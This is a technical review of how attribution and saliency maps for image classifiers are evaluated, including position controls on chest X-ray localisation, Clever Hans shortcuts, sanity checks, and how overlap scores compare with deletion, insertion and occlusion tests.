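Chest X-rays are more regular than photographs, since the patient stands in a standard position and the heart is always in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026) measured how this regularity affects localisation scores in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, and knew of no earlier chest X-ray study with a position control. The main dataset, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images. A program extracted labels for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, from radiologists' reports. A radiologist also drew 984 boxes on 880 of the images, covering eight of the findings. Qiu trained classifiers on the labels alone, three times per network, and converted their CAM and Grad-CAM maps into boxes.

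Qiu's position controls keep the size of the model's predicted box and change only its position, whereas a centre baseline can differ in both. The controls shift the box, place it at random, or centre it, and for each finding the model has to beat the best-scoring control. A box passes if its IoU with the annotation is at least 0.1, which is far more lenient than the 0.5 usual for photographs.

With DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, 48% of CAM's boxes passed, averaged over the eight findings, compared with 37% of the controls, which were misplaced copies of the model's own boxes. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 53% and 36%. The controls therefore scored about three quarters as high as CAM and two thirds as high as Grad-CAM.

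The average also hides large differences between findings. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), a fixed box passed every time on a second measure, which divides the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone. Qiu therefore calls only the other seven findings informative. CAM and Grad-CAM beat their controls on two to four of these seven, depending on the network and the measure. A win counted only if it was statistically significant in all three training runs, after a correction for testing seven findings. The test is strict because it selects the strongest control on the same boxes, so the true number may be higher.

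A low score can still contain real information about position. Grad-CAM found only 13% of lung nodules, but in each run it found 7 to 10 nodules that the control missed, and the control found none that Grad-CAM missed.

Qiu made a map without using the classifier, by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same place in 1,000 other X-rays and highlighting whatever looked unusual. The network used for the comparison was trained without disease labels. The map's boxes passed in 50% of cases, compared with 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM. Qiu does not claim that the three are equivalent, and Grad-CAM was significantly better in two of the three runs. Still, a map made without the classifier cannot explain it, and nobody could tell from these scores which of the three maps that was.

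The results were similar on a second dataset, CheXlocalize, where two radiologists had outlined the findings pixel by pixel. Qiu converted the outlines into 2,744 boxes on 584 images. CAM and Grad-CAM each beat their controls on two of eight findings by the measure based on predicted area, and on three by IoU. Grad-CAM's average was 59.8% and its control's was 60.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

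Radiologists can beat such controls, which might have been impossible if the findings hardly varied in position. Three other radiologists had marked the CheXlocalize test images for a human benchmark by Saporta and colleagues. Qiu treated their outlines as predictions and the first group's as the reference, then applied the same controls. By IoU, the radiologists beat the control on seven of eight findings. The number fell to four of eight when Qiu swapped the two groups' roles, and to five of seven with another rule for drawing boxes. At the lower end of these results, the radiologists' lead over the maps is modest. The comparison was also easier for the radiologists because it included only findings that both groups had marked.

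Qiu attributes the drop from seven to four to the size of the outlines. The benchmark group drew smaller ones, with a median area 0.68 times the reference group's. A smaller box gives a smaller control, which is less likely to hit anything by chance.

The same reasoning weakens Qiu's claim that the number of findings won is comparable between methods whose boxes differ in size. Qiu's reason is that each method faces a control the same size as its own boxes, but if that made the counts comparable, swapping the radiologists' roles should have mattered less. CAM's boxes had a median area nearly six times the annotated area, so an unusually strong control may explain some of its failures.

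### Box area, cut-off and box rule

If a predicted box contains the whole annotation and has $\rho$ times its area, the intersection is the annotation and the union is the predicted box, so the IoU is $1/\rho$. At a threshold of 0.1, a box that contains the annotation can therefore pass with up to ten times the annotation's area. A typical annotation in ChestX-ray14 covers 8.2% of the image, so a box six times as large would pass while covering nearly half the image.

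The cut-off on the map controls the predicted area. Qiu varied it for CAM, Grad-CAM and PACE, a new method that multiplies the CAM map by the map of unusual patches. In the table, the cut-off is a fraction of each map's range, and area is the median ratio of predicted to annotated area. The last two columns give the share of all 984 boxes that pass.

| Method | Cut-off | Area ratio | IoU at least 0.1 | IoU at least 0.5 |
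|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.527 | 0.141 |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.586 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.569 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.053 |
| PACE | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.636 | 0.097 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.50, PACE leads CAM by 0.108 on the lenient requirement. When CAM's boxes are about as small as PACE's, the lead is 0.050, so roughly half of it came from CAM's oversized boxes. On the strict requirement, PACE trails CAM by 0.043 at the usual cut-off but leads by 0.038 when the boxes are of similar size. CAM's smaller boxes probably do worse on the strict requirement because many of the boxes that met it were on large findings, such as an enlarged heart, which a small box no longer covers.

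On CheXlocalize, the median box was 3.56 times the annotated area for CAM and 0.76 times for PACE. At the shared cut-off, PACE scored 0.056 lower than CAM on the lenient requirement. When Qiu kept the same maps but adjusted the cut-offs so that both methods drew boxes of similar size, PACE scored 0.013 higher, but the difference was not significant.

The rule that turns the surviving pixels into a box can matter even more. Qiu compared the usual box around the largest connected region with a box around the region containing the map's highest value and a box around all surviving pixels. Across the three rules, accuracy on the lenient requirement varied by 0.021 for CAM and 0.012 for Grad-CAM. PACE's accuracy varied by 0.216, falling from 0.636 to 0.420 when the box was drawn around the region with the highest value, and it scored below CAM and Grad-CAM under both alternative rules.

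The difference comes from how scattered the maps are. A box around everything had 1.31 times the area of the usual box for CAM and 4.74 times for PACE, whose maps break into separate patches. Across 13 kinds of map, this ratio closely predicted how much the box rule mattered (rank correlation 0.90), although many of the 13 were variants of one another. Someone who tested only CAM and Grad-CAM could reasonably have concluded that the rule matters little.

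PACE is weak evidence for anything beyond these effects. Qiu acknowledges choosing the comparison network, the way of combining the two maps, the cut-off and the box rule on the same 984 boxes used for scoring, because ChestX-ray14 has no separate boxes for tuning. Repeating the choice on half of the patients led to the same settings, but Qiu had already seen the other half. In a cleaner test, Qiu applied PACE unchanged to CheXlocalize, where it beat Grad-CAM by 0.042 and lost to CAM by 0.056 at the lenient requirement. PACE also agreed least with the classifier in an occlusion test. The position controls on CAM and Grad-CAM are less exposed to this tuning problem because Qiu did not design those methods.

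### What a reported score needs

Papers that report box accuracy should therefore also report the score of a control, preferably the strongest of several boxes the same size as the model's. They should state the cut-off and the annotated images used to choose it. They should also state the box rule, because the score does not show how fragmented the maps were. Finally, they should give the ratio of predicted to annotated area, since two methods with the same cut-off may draw boxes of very different sizes, and the ratio lets readers see whether a lenient IoU requirement favoured one of them.

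Relevance mass accuracy doesn't require choosing a box or a cut-off, but it still needs a control. A map with the same value everywhere scores $|O|/N$, the object's share of the image area. In the video clips of Trędowicz and colleagues, random maps had 49% of their mass inside the boxes, so Layer-CAM's 68% and READ's 86% should be compared with that figure. The same percentages would be much more impressive on a dataset with small objects.

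## The argument from overlap to correctness

A map that clearly beats its position controls must be responding to something in the photograph. It can still be wrong about the classifier, because an attribution method may pick out an object that the classifier never used. Anyone who reads a high overlap score as evidence of correctness therefore needs an argument along these lines:

1. The model relies on the object.
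2. The annotation marks the part of the object that the model relies on.
3. A correct map therefore falls inside the annotation.
4. An incorrect map usually does not.

If all four statements are true, higher overlap indicates a more correct map.

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues ask whether localisation makes sense as a test of soundness, their word for correctness, and answer, "We do not think so." If the model relied on something other than the object, the method with the lower localisation score may have explained the model better. They also object that the annotation takes no account of the model, and that people who grade explanations by intuition could never recognise a model that had learned something people don't yet know.

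These objections show that the argument can fail. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real classifiers rely on something other than the object, and on how easily an incorrect map can still highlight the object.

### Classifiers that rely on something else

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers trained on Pascal VOC. One was a neural network and the other an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well, but relevance propagation maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network and the lower left corner of the image for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source.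 Hardly anyone looks through all 9,963 images in the dataset, and the tags had gone unnoticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs to check. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

An annotator's mask of the horse is the same for both systems. When the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, a correct map of its evidence would score close to zero against that mask, while an incorrect map that outlined the horse would score highly. The maps that led to the discovery would therefore have counted as failures under an overlap score.

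When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically grouped the network's heatmaps, they found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture. Software had added the padding to make the images square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the network's reliance on the padding. So the same model can rely on the object for one class and partly on something else for another.

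*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a different kind of model, an anomaly detector, to treat horse photographs as unusual and ImageNet pictures as normal. The detector's heatmaps also highlighted the source tags, and it gave high anomaly scores to bars, grids and fences.

These cases don't show how common the problem is. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured it by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as bird and insect, and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of one architecture, ResNet-50, after two kinds of training. Guessing among the nine classes would give an accuracy of 11%.

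| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The second and third rows involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference between them measures the effect of the background's class alone. That effect is 6 points for the first network and 14 for the second, although the two are equally accurate on the original photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not show whether a classifier relies on the object. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the effect differs between the networks. They found no evidence that the number of training images or how finely the classes were divided was responsible.

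Classifiers trained on the nine classes got about 35% of the test images right in their original form but wrong once the object was placed on a random background. Xiao and colleagues count these as images that require the background. Some of the errors probably come from the pasting itself, since the second network's accuracy fell 6 points even with a background of the right class. They also found that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified when the background was chosen to cause that error, though this worst case is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs.

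Newer models still use backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. Accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points when the models saw only the object on a plain background. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still chose the right class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was also 9 to 19 points lower when backgrounds came from the classes least similar to the object's than when they came from the most similar.

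Bersch and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the object and to a lesser extent on the context. That conclusion is fair, and it is more favourable to overlap scores than the horse classifier was. But an average over thousands of images does not show what a model relied on in any one of them.

### Correct maps that fall outside the annotation

Even if the classifier relies on the bird, it may use only the beak, so a correct map may have a low IoU with a mask of the whole bird.

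A less obvious difficulty is that the meaning of the numbers in a map depends on the method's assumptions. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct is usually ill-posed until somebody states the assumptions behind each. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline image, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets the value zero regardless of how the classifier uses it. If the photograph shows a black bird against a pale sky, all the nonzero values fall on the sky. The map may accurately describe how the classifier's score changes as the photograph fades in from black, even though it doesn't overlap the bird at all. Using an average or blurred image as the baseline would give a different map of the same prediction.

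One could reply that a map without the bird is incorrect if the classifier relied on the bird. That reply preserves the premise, but a low score could then be due to a poor method or merely to a baseline that does not suit the photograph.

### Incorrect maps that fall on the object

A method that mostly traces edges will produce a map that looks like the object whatever the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and redrawing the map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its output should change considerably.

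Guided backpropagation did badly. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the maps looked virtually the same for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. In a second test, they trained networks on random labels, and the maps from several methods still showed a recognisable zero when the input was a handwritten 0.

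Sources disagree on how many methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts two that passed fully, while Mucsányi and colleagues count three: plain gradients, Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They add that SmoothGrad's maps came to resemble a noisy edge drawing, and that earlier versions of the paper gave noticeably different results. Some similarity measures also registered a change where the maps looked much the same to the eye, so deciding whether a method passed is partly a matter of judgement.

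Relevance propagation has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the shape of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised. A modified version of the method removed much of the shape.

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the test should require only that the map change substantially with the model, because a network with random weights still carries some information about its input. A simple classifier trained on top of such a network can reach about 4% accuracy on ImageNet. Researchers still use the test in this form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports large changes in its transformer's maps after randomisation. But passing the test is weak evidence of correctness, since a map can change with the weights and be wrong every time.

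A method that fails a test of correctness does not necessarily get high overlap. Guided backpropagation tends to produce thin outlines, which cover little of a mask, and it scored below a centred blob in one of Choe and colleagues' comparisons. A program built to find objects does not have this problem. The maps from Choe and colleagues' small segmentation network would have ranked first if somebody had submitted them as explanations.

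People can also produce misleading maps deliberately. Sarpong and Commey cite work that used adversarial manipulation to produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction.

A map can accurately show information inside the network but misrepresent the decision. Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, a transformer that gathers information from the image's patches into one summary, which determines the class. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right object, but the summary did not. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed, which suggests that the patches held usable information. In these images, a map of the patch evidence would overlap well with the object even though the network had given a different answer.

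### A correct map at 80% and a wrong one at 95%

The pointing game can rank a method that ignores the classifier above one that explains it correctly. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 80 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. A perfectly correct attribution method points at the object in only those 80 photographs, so it scores 80%. A program that finds salient objects, and does not use the classifier, locates the object in 95 photographs, so it scores 95% and ranks higher.

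If the program's misses are unrelated to the classifier, about 19 of its 95 hits are in photographs where the classifier used the background. Any method that scores above 80% here must be wrong about some photographs. But the person computing the scores doesn't know about the 80%, and will take 95% as the better result.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let $r$ be the share of photographs in which the model's evidence lies on the annotated object. Let $q$ be the share for which a method's map is correct, and $h$ the share of its incorrect maps that hit the object anyway. If the method's errors are unrelated to where the evidence lies, its expected score is

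$$S=qr+(1-q)h=h+q(r-h).$$

A more correct method gets a higher score only if $r$ is greater than $h$. Together, the first three premises mean that $r$ is close to 1, and the fourth means that $h$ is low. If $r=0.8$ and incorrect maps hit the object 30% of the time, then $S=0.3+0.5q$, and the score is a reasonable guide to correctness. If incorrect maps instead hit the object 95% of the time, with the same $r$, then $S=0.95-0.15q$, and every improvement in correctness lowers the score.

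### Where the inference can work

The premises can be true of a particular model, and researchers can test whether they are. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. The network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets with the same objects on different backgrounds. On backgrounds alone it scored 15%, barely better than guessing. If a map for this network highlights the reeds behind a bird, the map is probably wrong.

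Evidence that a model relies on objects has to come from edited images of this kind, because using the maps under test would make the argument circular. It also has to cover the class in question, since a network that relies on the object to classify horses may rely on image padding to classify aeroplanes. Few ordinary classifiers will meet this standard, since training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs. Some datasets meet it by construction, because only the object can determine the label. Even then, a high score is weak evidence that a map is correct if incorrect maps often highlight the object too.

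Overlap scores are more promising for detecting near-random maps. If a classifier has been shown to rely on objects, and a method's maps overlap with those objects no better than shuffled maps do, something is probably wrong with the method. This inference requires the right chance level for the dataset and annotated regions large enough for the method to resolve. Without evidence that the classifier relies on the objects, the maps may be correctly highlighting something else the classifier uses, such as a source tag in the image.

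People also defend overlap as a quick first filter before slower tests. Whether this works depends on what happens to the maps that fail. In the invented case, discarding every map that misses the object removes 20 of the correct method's 100 maps and only 5 of the object finder's. Those 20 are the maps that would have shown that the classifier used the background. A filter makes more sense for whole methods than for single maps. Methods would pass if they scored above the strongest position control, and those that passed would not be ranked. Someone should then investigate any method that fails, because the classifier may be at fault.

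### One map, several methods or several models

For a single map, a hit is often weak evidence that the map is correct. Suppose a map is as likely to be correct as not, and correct maps hit the object at the same rate as before, $r = 0.8$. If incorrect maps hit it 30% of the time, a hit raises the probability that the map is correct from 50% to 73%. If incorrect maps hit it 95% of the time, a hit lowers that probability to 46%. Editing the photograph gives better evidence about a single decision, as it did with the horse tags.

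Comparing methods on the same model and photographs is safer, because the model's reliance on the object is the same for all of them. But a less accurate method may still score higher if its errors land on the object more often. Suppose correct maps hit the object 80% of the time. Method A is correct for 90% of photographs, and its errors hit the object 30% of the time, so it scores 75%. Method B is correct for only 50%, but its errors hit the object 95% of the time, so it scores 87.5%. First checking whether the maps change when the model's weights are randomised would exclude a method whose maps hardly depend on the model, but not one that finds objects using the model's own features.

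When researchers compare models under one attribution method, the models may also differ in how much they rely on the object. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares 11 ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers with 7 to 303 million parameters. Four of the models were pretrained on other images, and the rest were trained from scratch. Cedro and Chlebus drew maps with five attribution methods and compared them with masks on three datasets. One dataset contains photographs of pets, and the other two contain chest X-rays with masks of COVID-19 infection or of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung).

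They define explanation quality as agreement with the mask and measure it with relevance rank accuracy and dual-polarity precision. Dual-polarity precision is the average of the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it.

Larger models had no consistent advantage. Of 90 statistical comparisons between model sizes, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest model in its family scored highest in 11, and smaller models matched or beat it in the remaining 31. Most differences were negligible or small.

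The scores were also low, and how low depends on the size of the masks, because a random ordering of the pixels has an expected rank accuracy equal to the mask's share of the image. The third column of the table therefore also gives the approximate chance level. The second column gives each model's AUC, the probability that it rates a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Dataset | AUC | Mask's share of image | Rank accuracy, all models and methods |
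|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 |

Many of these maps score barely above chance, even on the pet photographs. The pneumothorax scores are very low, but the best of them is more than twice the chance level. Dual-polarity precision needs a similar correction for chance. Cedro and Chlebus compare Grad-CAM, which has no negative values, with a baseline of 0, but a map with the same positive value everywhere would score half the share of the image that the mask covers. That is about 0.15 on the pets, where Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225.

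Cedro and Chlebus offer two explanations for the pneumothorax results. The models may rely on something outside the marked region, such as an imaging artefact, or the masks may be so small that slight errors in position greatly lower the score. Small masks are a particular problem for Grad-CAM. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of a standard ResNet has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels, while the average mask covers only 709. The results are a good reason to test these models on edited X-rays, but they don't establish that the models use artefacts. Cedro and Chlebus also acknowledge that the masks may leave out relevant context.

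An increase in the score is just as ambiguous. Suppose incorrect maps hit the object 30% of the time, the model relies on the object in 60% of images, and half the maps are correct. The expected score is then 45%, and it rises to 52.5% if the share of correct maps rises to 75%. It also rises to 52.5% if the share of correct maps stays at half but the model relies on the object in 75% of images.

The results on the pet photographs are a real example. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy was 0.373 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.458 for one pretrained on ImageNet. Cedro and Chlebus also gave ten layers of each network random weights and measured how much the maps changed, as one minus the correlation between old and new maps. For Grad-CAM, the change was 0.59 for the network trained from scratch and 0.90 for the pretrained one, so the pretrained network's maps depended more on what it had learned.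 Pretraining may have made the network rely more on the animal, made Grad-CAM show more accurately what the network relied on, or both. Putting the animals on new backgrounds and comparing how much accuracy each network lost would show whether one relied on the animal more than the other.

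## Whether overlap scores agree with perturbation tests

Computing an overlap score requires only a map and an annotation, while a perturbation test also requires running the classifier on altered copies of the image. If overlap is a sign of correctness, maps with higher overlap should do better on perturbation tests, at least for classifiers that rely on the annotated object. In experiments on photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, they did so only some of the time, and often did not.

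### Deletion, insertion and patch occlusion

Deletion measures how quickly the classifier loses its answer when the highest-ranked pixels disappear:

1. Sort the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the first few with something uninformative, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Run the classifier and note the probability it gives to the original class.
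4. Replace the next few pixels, and continue until nothing of the photograph is left.
5. Average the probabilities.

Insertion goes the other way, starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the pixels in the same order. Schinagl and colleagues write the two scores as averages over all $N$ pixels,

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c(x_{-k}),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c(x_{+k}).$$

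Here $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, $x_{-k}$ is the photograph without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and $x_{+k}$ is the blank image with only those $k$ pixels restored. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

If the photograph is divided into beak, wings, reeds and sky, the classifier that relied only on the beak and the reeds might give "bird" a probability of 0.9 with both of those parts visible, 0.5 with one and 0.1 with neither. A correct map ranks the beak and reeds first, so its deletion score is the average of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.2. A silhouette of the bird ranks the beak and wings first and scores 0.3. On insertion, the correct map scores 0.8 and the silhouette 0.7. The correct map does better on both tests, although only one of its top two parts lies on the bird.

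Patch occlusion makes a second map to compare with the first. The experimenter covers each patch of a grid in turn with the sliding grey window and records how much the model's score for its answer falls. A 16 by 16 grid takes 256 runs. A rank correlation then compares the order of the patches in the two maps. It is negative if the orders tend to be opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Hiding one patch at a time misses redundant evidence. If either the beak or the reeds alone were enough for a probability of 0.9, hiding one of them would not lower the probability, and patch occlusion would give both an importance of zero. Deletion would show the drop once both were removed.

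### Eight attribution methods on ordinary photographs

*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) reports the most direct comparison on photographs. It uses the pointing game and several perturbation tests to score maps from eight methods, for two networks trained on ImageNet. One of these tests, ROAD, is a version of deletion that fills the removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50. Among the methods, AdaSISE is a relative of RISE that uses the network's own feature maps as masks, and TAME trains an extra attention component to draw the map.

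| Method | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSISE | 92.8% | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 |
| RISE | 91.9% | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.3% | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 83.7% | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| TAME | 83.3% | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 |
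| Integrated Gradients | 81.7% | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Relevance propagation | 80.3% | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 |

The two methods with the best pointing-game scores also do best on insertion and ROAD, but the two with the worst pointing-game scores do best on deletion. Across the eight methods' average scores, the rank correlation with the pointing game is 0.50 for insertion, 0.38 for ROAD and −0.45 for deletion. With only eight methods, any of these correlations could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show whether overlap scores agree with perturbation tests.

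Vandersmissen and Oramas relied more on comparisons between photographs, checking for each method whether the maps that hit the object also did better on the perturbation tests. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.13 for insertion, −0.05 to 0.09 for deletion, and −0.13 to 0.06 for ROAD, so whether a map hit the object barely predicted its other scores. They conclude that good localisation does not imply good explanation, and advise against using the pointing game or segmentation to evaluate explanations.

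These correlations support that advice less strongly than they seem to, though it may still be right. Since at least 80% of the maps hit the object, the pointing game could not distinguish very well between photographs. The photographs also affect the perturbation scores. If the classifier gives its answer a very high probability, that probability may stay high for most of both tests, which produces a good insertion score and a bad deletion score whatever the map.

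Differences in confidence between photographs may also explain much of the conflict that Vandersmissen and Oramas found between insertion and deletion. The two scores correlated at −0.64 to −0.72, after an adjustment so that a positive value would mean agreement. Vandersmissen and Oramas take this to mean that the two tests rest on opposite ideas of a good explanation. Subtracting the score of a randomly ordered map for the same photograph would remove some of the effect of confidence.

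### Localisation, randomisation and repeatability on chest X-rays

An early example of a method that located findings well but failed another test comes from chest X-rays. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attribution methods on X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. XRAI, which adds up attributions over regions of the image, was the best at localisation. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a score close to pixel average precision, was 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia.

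Using the average of all the annotations in the training and validation data as the map for every patient scored 0.142 and 0.465. XRAI was the only method that clearly beat this average on both datasets. Networks trained to find the abnormalities scored higher still, at 0.404 and 0.596.

XRAI was also the most repeatable method, as its maps from two separately trained copies of a network were more alike than any other method's. But when Arun and colleagues gave the network random weights, XRAI's maps changed too little to pass their test on either dataset. To pass, a method's maps from before and after the randomisation had to differ at least as much as maps of two different X-rays usually do. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets.

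One plausible reason is that XRAI's regions come from the image, so part of the map's shape stays the same whatever the network has learned. That would improve its localisation and repeatability scores but worsen its randomisation score. But XRAI's maps did depend partly on the network, because those from trained networks localised better than those from random ones. Guided backpropagation also passed this test on both datasets, despite its poor results in Adebayo and colleagues' earlier work, so whether a method passes depends on how much change the test requires.

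### Vision-language models and radiologists' annotations

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. Developers often present its attention weights as a heatmap of the evidence for its answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested such heatmaps for several models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Three were versions of Google's medical model MedGemma-4B: the original and two that gave more consistent answers to reworded questions after further training.

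They measured overlap on 643 cases from CheXlocalize. The best maps, made by multiplying attention by its gradient, scored about 40% to 51% in the pointing game, depending on the version. Grad-CAM maps from the control, an ordinary DenseNet-121 X-ray classifier, scored 37.5%. By this measure, the vision-language models' maps looked at least as good as the classifier's.

The occlusion results looked much worse. On another dataset, PadChest, they hid each patch of a 16 by 16 grid in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the heatmaps. The same kind of map had correlations of −0.19 to −0.26, so the patches it ranked highly tended to affect the answer slightly less. Integrated Gradients gave similar correlations.

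These figures count any change in the answer's strength when a patch is hidden, whether an increase or a decrease. For raw attention, Sadanandan and Behzadan also used a version in which only patches that supported the answer rank highly. With that version, the correlation for the original MedGemma stayed negative but shrank from −0.26 to −0.10, so its size depended heavily on how importance was defined.

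The overlap results of 40% to 51% come from CheXlocalize and the negative occlusion correlations come from PadChest, so together they don't show that maps with good overlap failed the occlusion test. On PadChest, the original MedGemma's raw attention scored 0.037 on overlap with the radiologists' boxes, and 0.042 to 0.052 with boxes moved elsewhere or placed at random. Raw attention therefore did poorly on both tests on PadChest. Showing a real conflict between the tests would require running both on the same X-rays with the gradient-based maps.

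The occlusion maps also overlapped more with the radiologists' boxes than the attention maps did. For the original model, 14.8% of the occlusion map's mass lay inside the box, compared with 8.7% for attention. If the occlusion map is closer to what the model relied on, the more correct map had the higher overlap here.

On a third dataset, VinDr-CXR, attention and occlusion had a weak positive correlation of 0.05 to 0.06. Overlap was also poor, and attention outperformed shuffled controls in only 27% to 33% of cases.

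The classifier controls are of limited use. Both classifiers' maps had significantly more overlap than shuffled maps, which shows that the overlap measures could detect a signal in X-rays. On insertion, DenseNet-121 scored 0.690 with its own map and 0.666 with a random order, a gain of 0.024. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the vision-language models' gains small by comparison, but the limit they give for those gains is also 0.024. They report no occlusion correlations for the classifiers, so the controls cannot show what value a good map would get on that test.

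### The best loose overlap with the weakest link to the classifier

Qiu supplies such correlations for chest X-ray classifiers. The test used the same 984 boxes as the overlap scores and occluded patches in a 16 by 16 grid. PACE, the map that multiplies CAM by a map of unusual patches, had the best overlap at the lenient requirement and followed the classifier least. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

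| Map | IoU at least 0.1 | IoU at least 0.5 | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.527 | 0.141 | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.569 | 0.123 | 0.205 |
| PACE | 0.636 | 0.097 | 0.154 |

The order by occlusion is exactly the reverse of the order by lenient overlap. The occlusion order was the same on the two other networks and on CheXlocalize, where the correlations were 0.238, 0.197 and 0.139. Qiu's convincing explanation is that half of PACE's information comes from a network that had no part in the classification. That information helps find abnormal tissue but makes the map a worse description of the classifier.

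With the strict overlap requirement, however, the maps rank in the same order as with occlusion. But that order changes when all three methods produce boxes of similar size, with PACE moving ahead of the other two. A researcher could therefore report agreement or disagreement from the same maps by choosing the IoU requirement and the cut-off.

None of these correlations is high, even for CAM, which in these networks divides the class score exactly at the last layer. A CAM value describes one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, but the features in that cell depend on a much wider part of the X-ray, so hiding one patch can change several cells. The grid is also too coarse to rank 256 patches accurately. A correlation of 0.2 therefore does not necessarily mean that a map is mostly wrong. The correlations are most useful for comparing maps of the same classifier.

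Qiu says the Grad-CAM result of 0.205 reproduces Sadanandan and Behzadan's occlusion correlation of 0.209 for DenseNet-121. But in their paper, 0.209 is the share of the map's mass inside the radiologists' masks, so the occlusion result still lacks independent replication.

### Models that hardly use the image

LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation on PadChest (0.137) in Sadanandan and Behzadan's comparison, but this does not necessarily mean that its attention explains its answers. The model gave the same answer from the question alone in 99.1% of cases, and only 0.5% of its occlusion map's mass lay inside the radiologists' boxes. The correlation compares the order of the patches, so it can be positive even if hiding any of them has almost no effect.

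In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the image by keeping the question fixed and replacing the whole X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer for the new X-ray was either the same or the opposite. A model that uses the relevant evidence should keep a correct answer when the new X-ray has the same answer and change it when the new X-ray has the opposite one.

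Four of the six systems that received images showed this pattern to some extent. They changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, and 18% to 26% when it did not. They therefore kept about half of the answers they should have changed. Of the other two, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about as many answers with either kind of swap.

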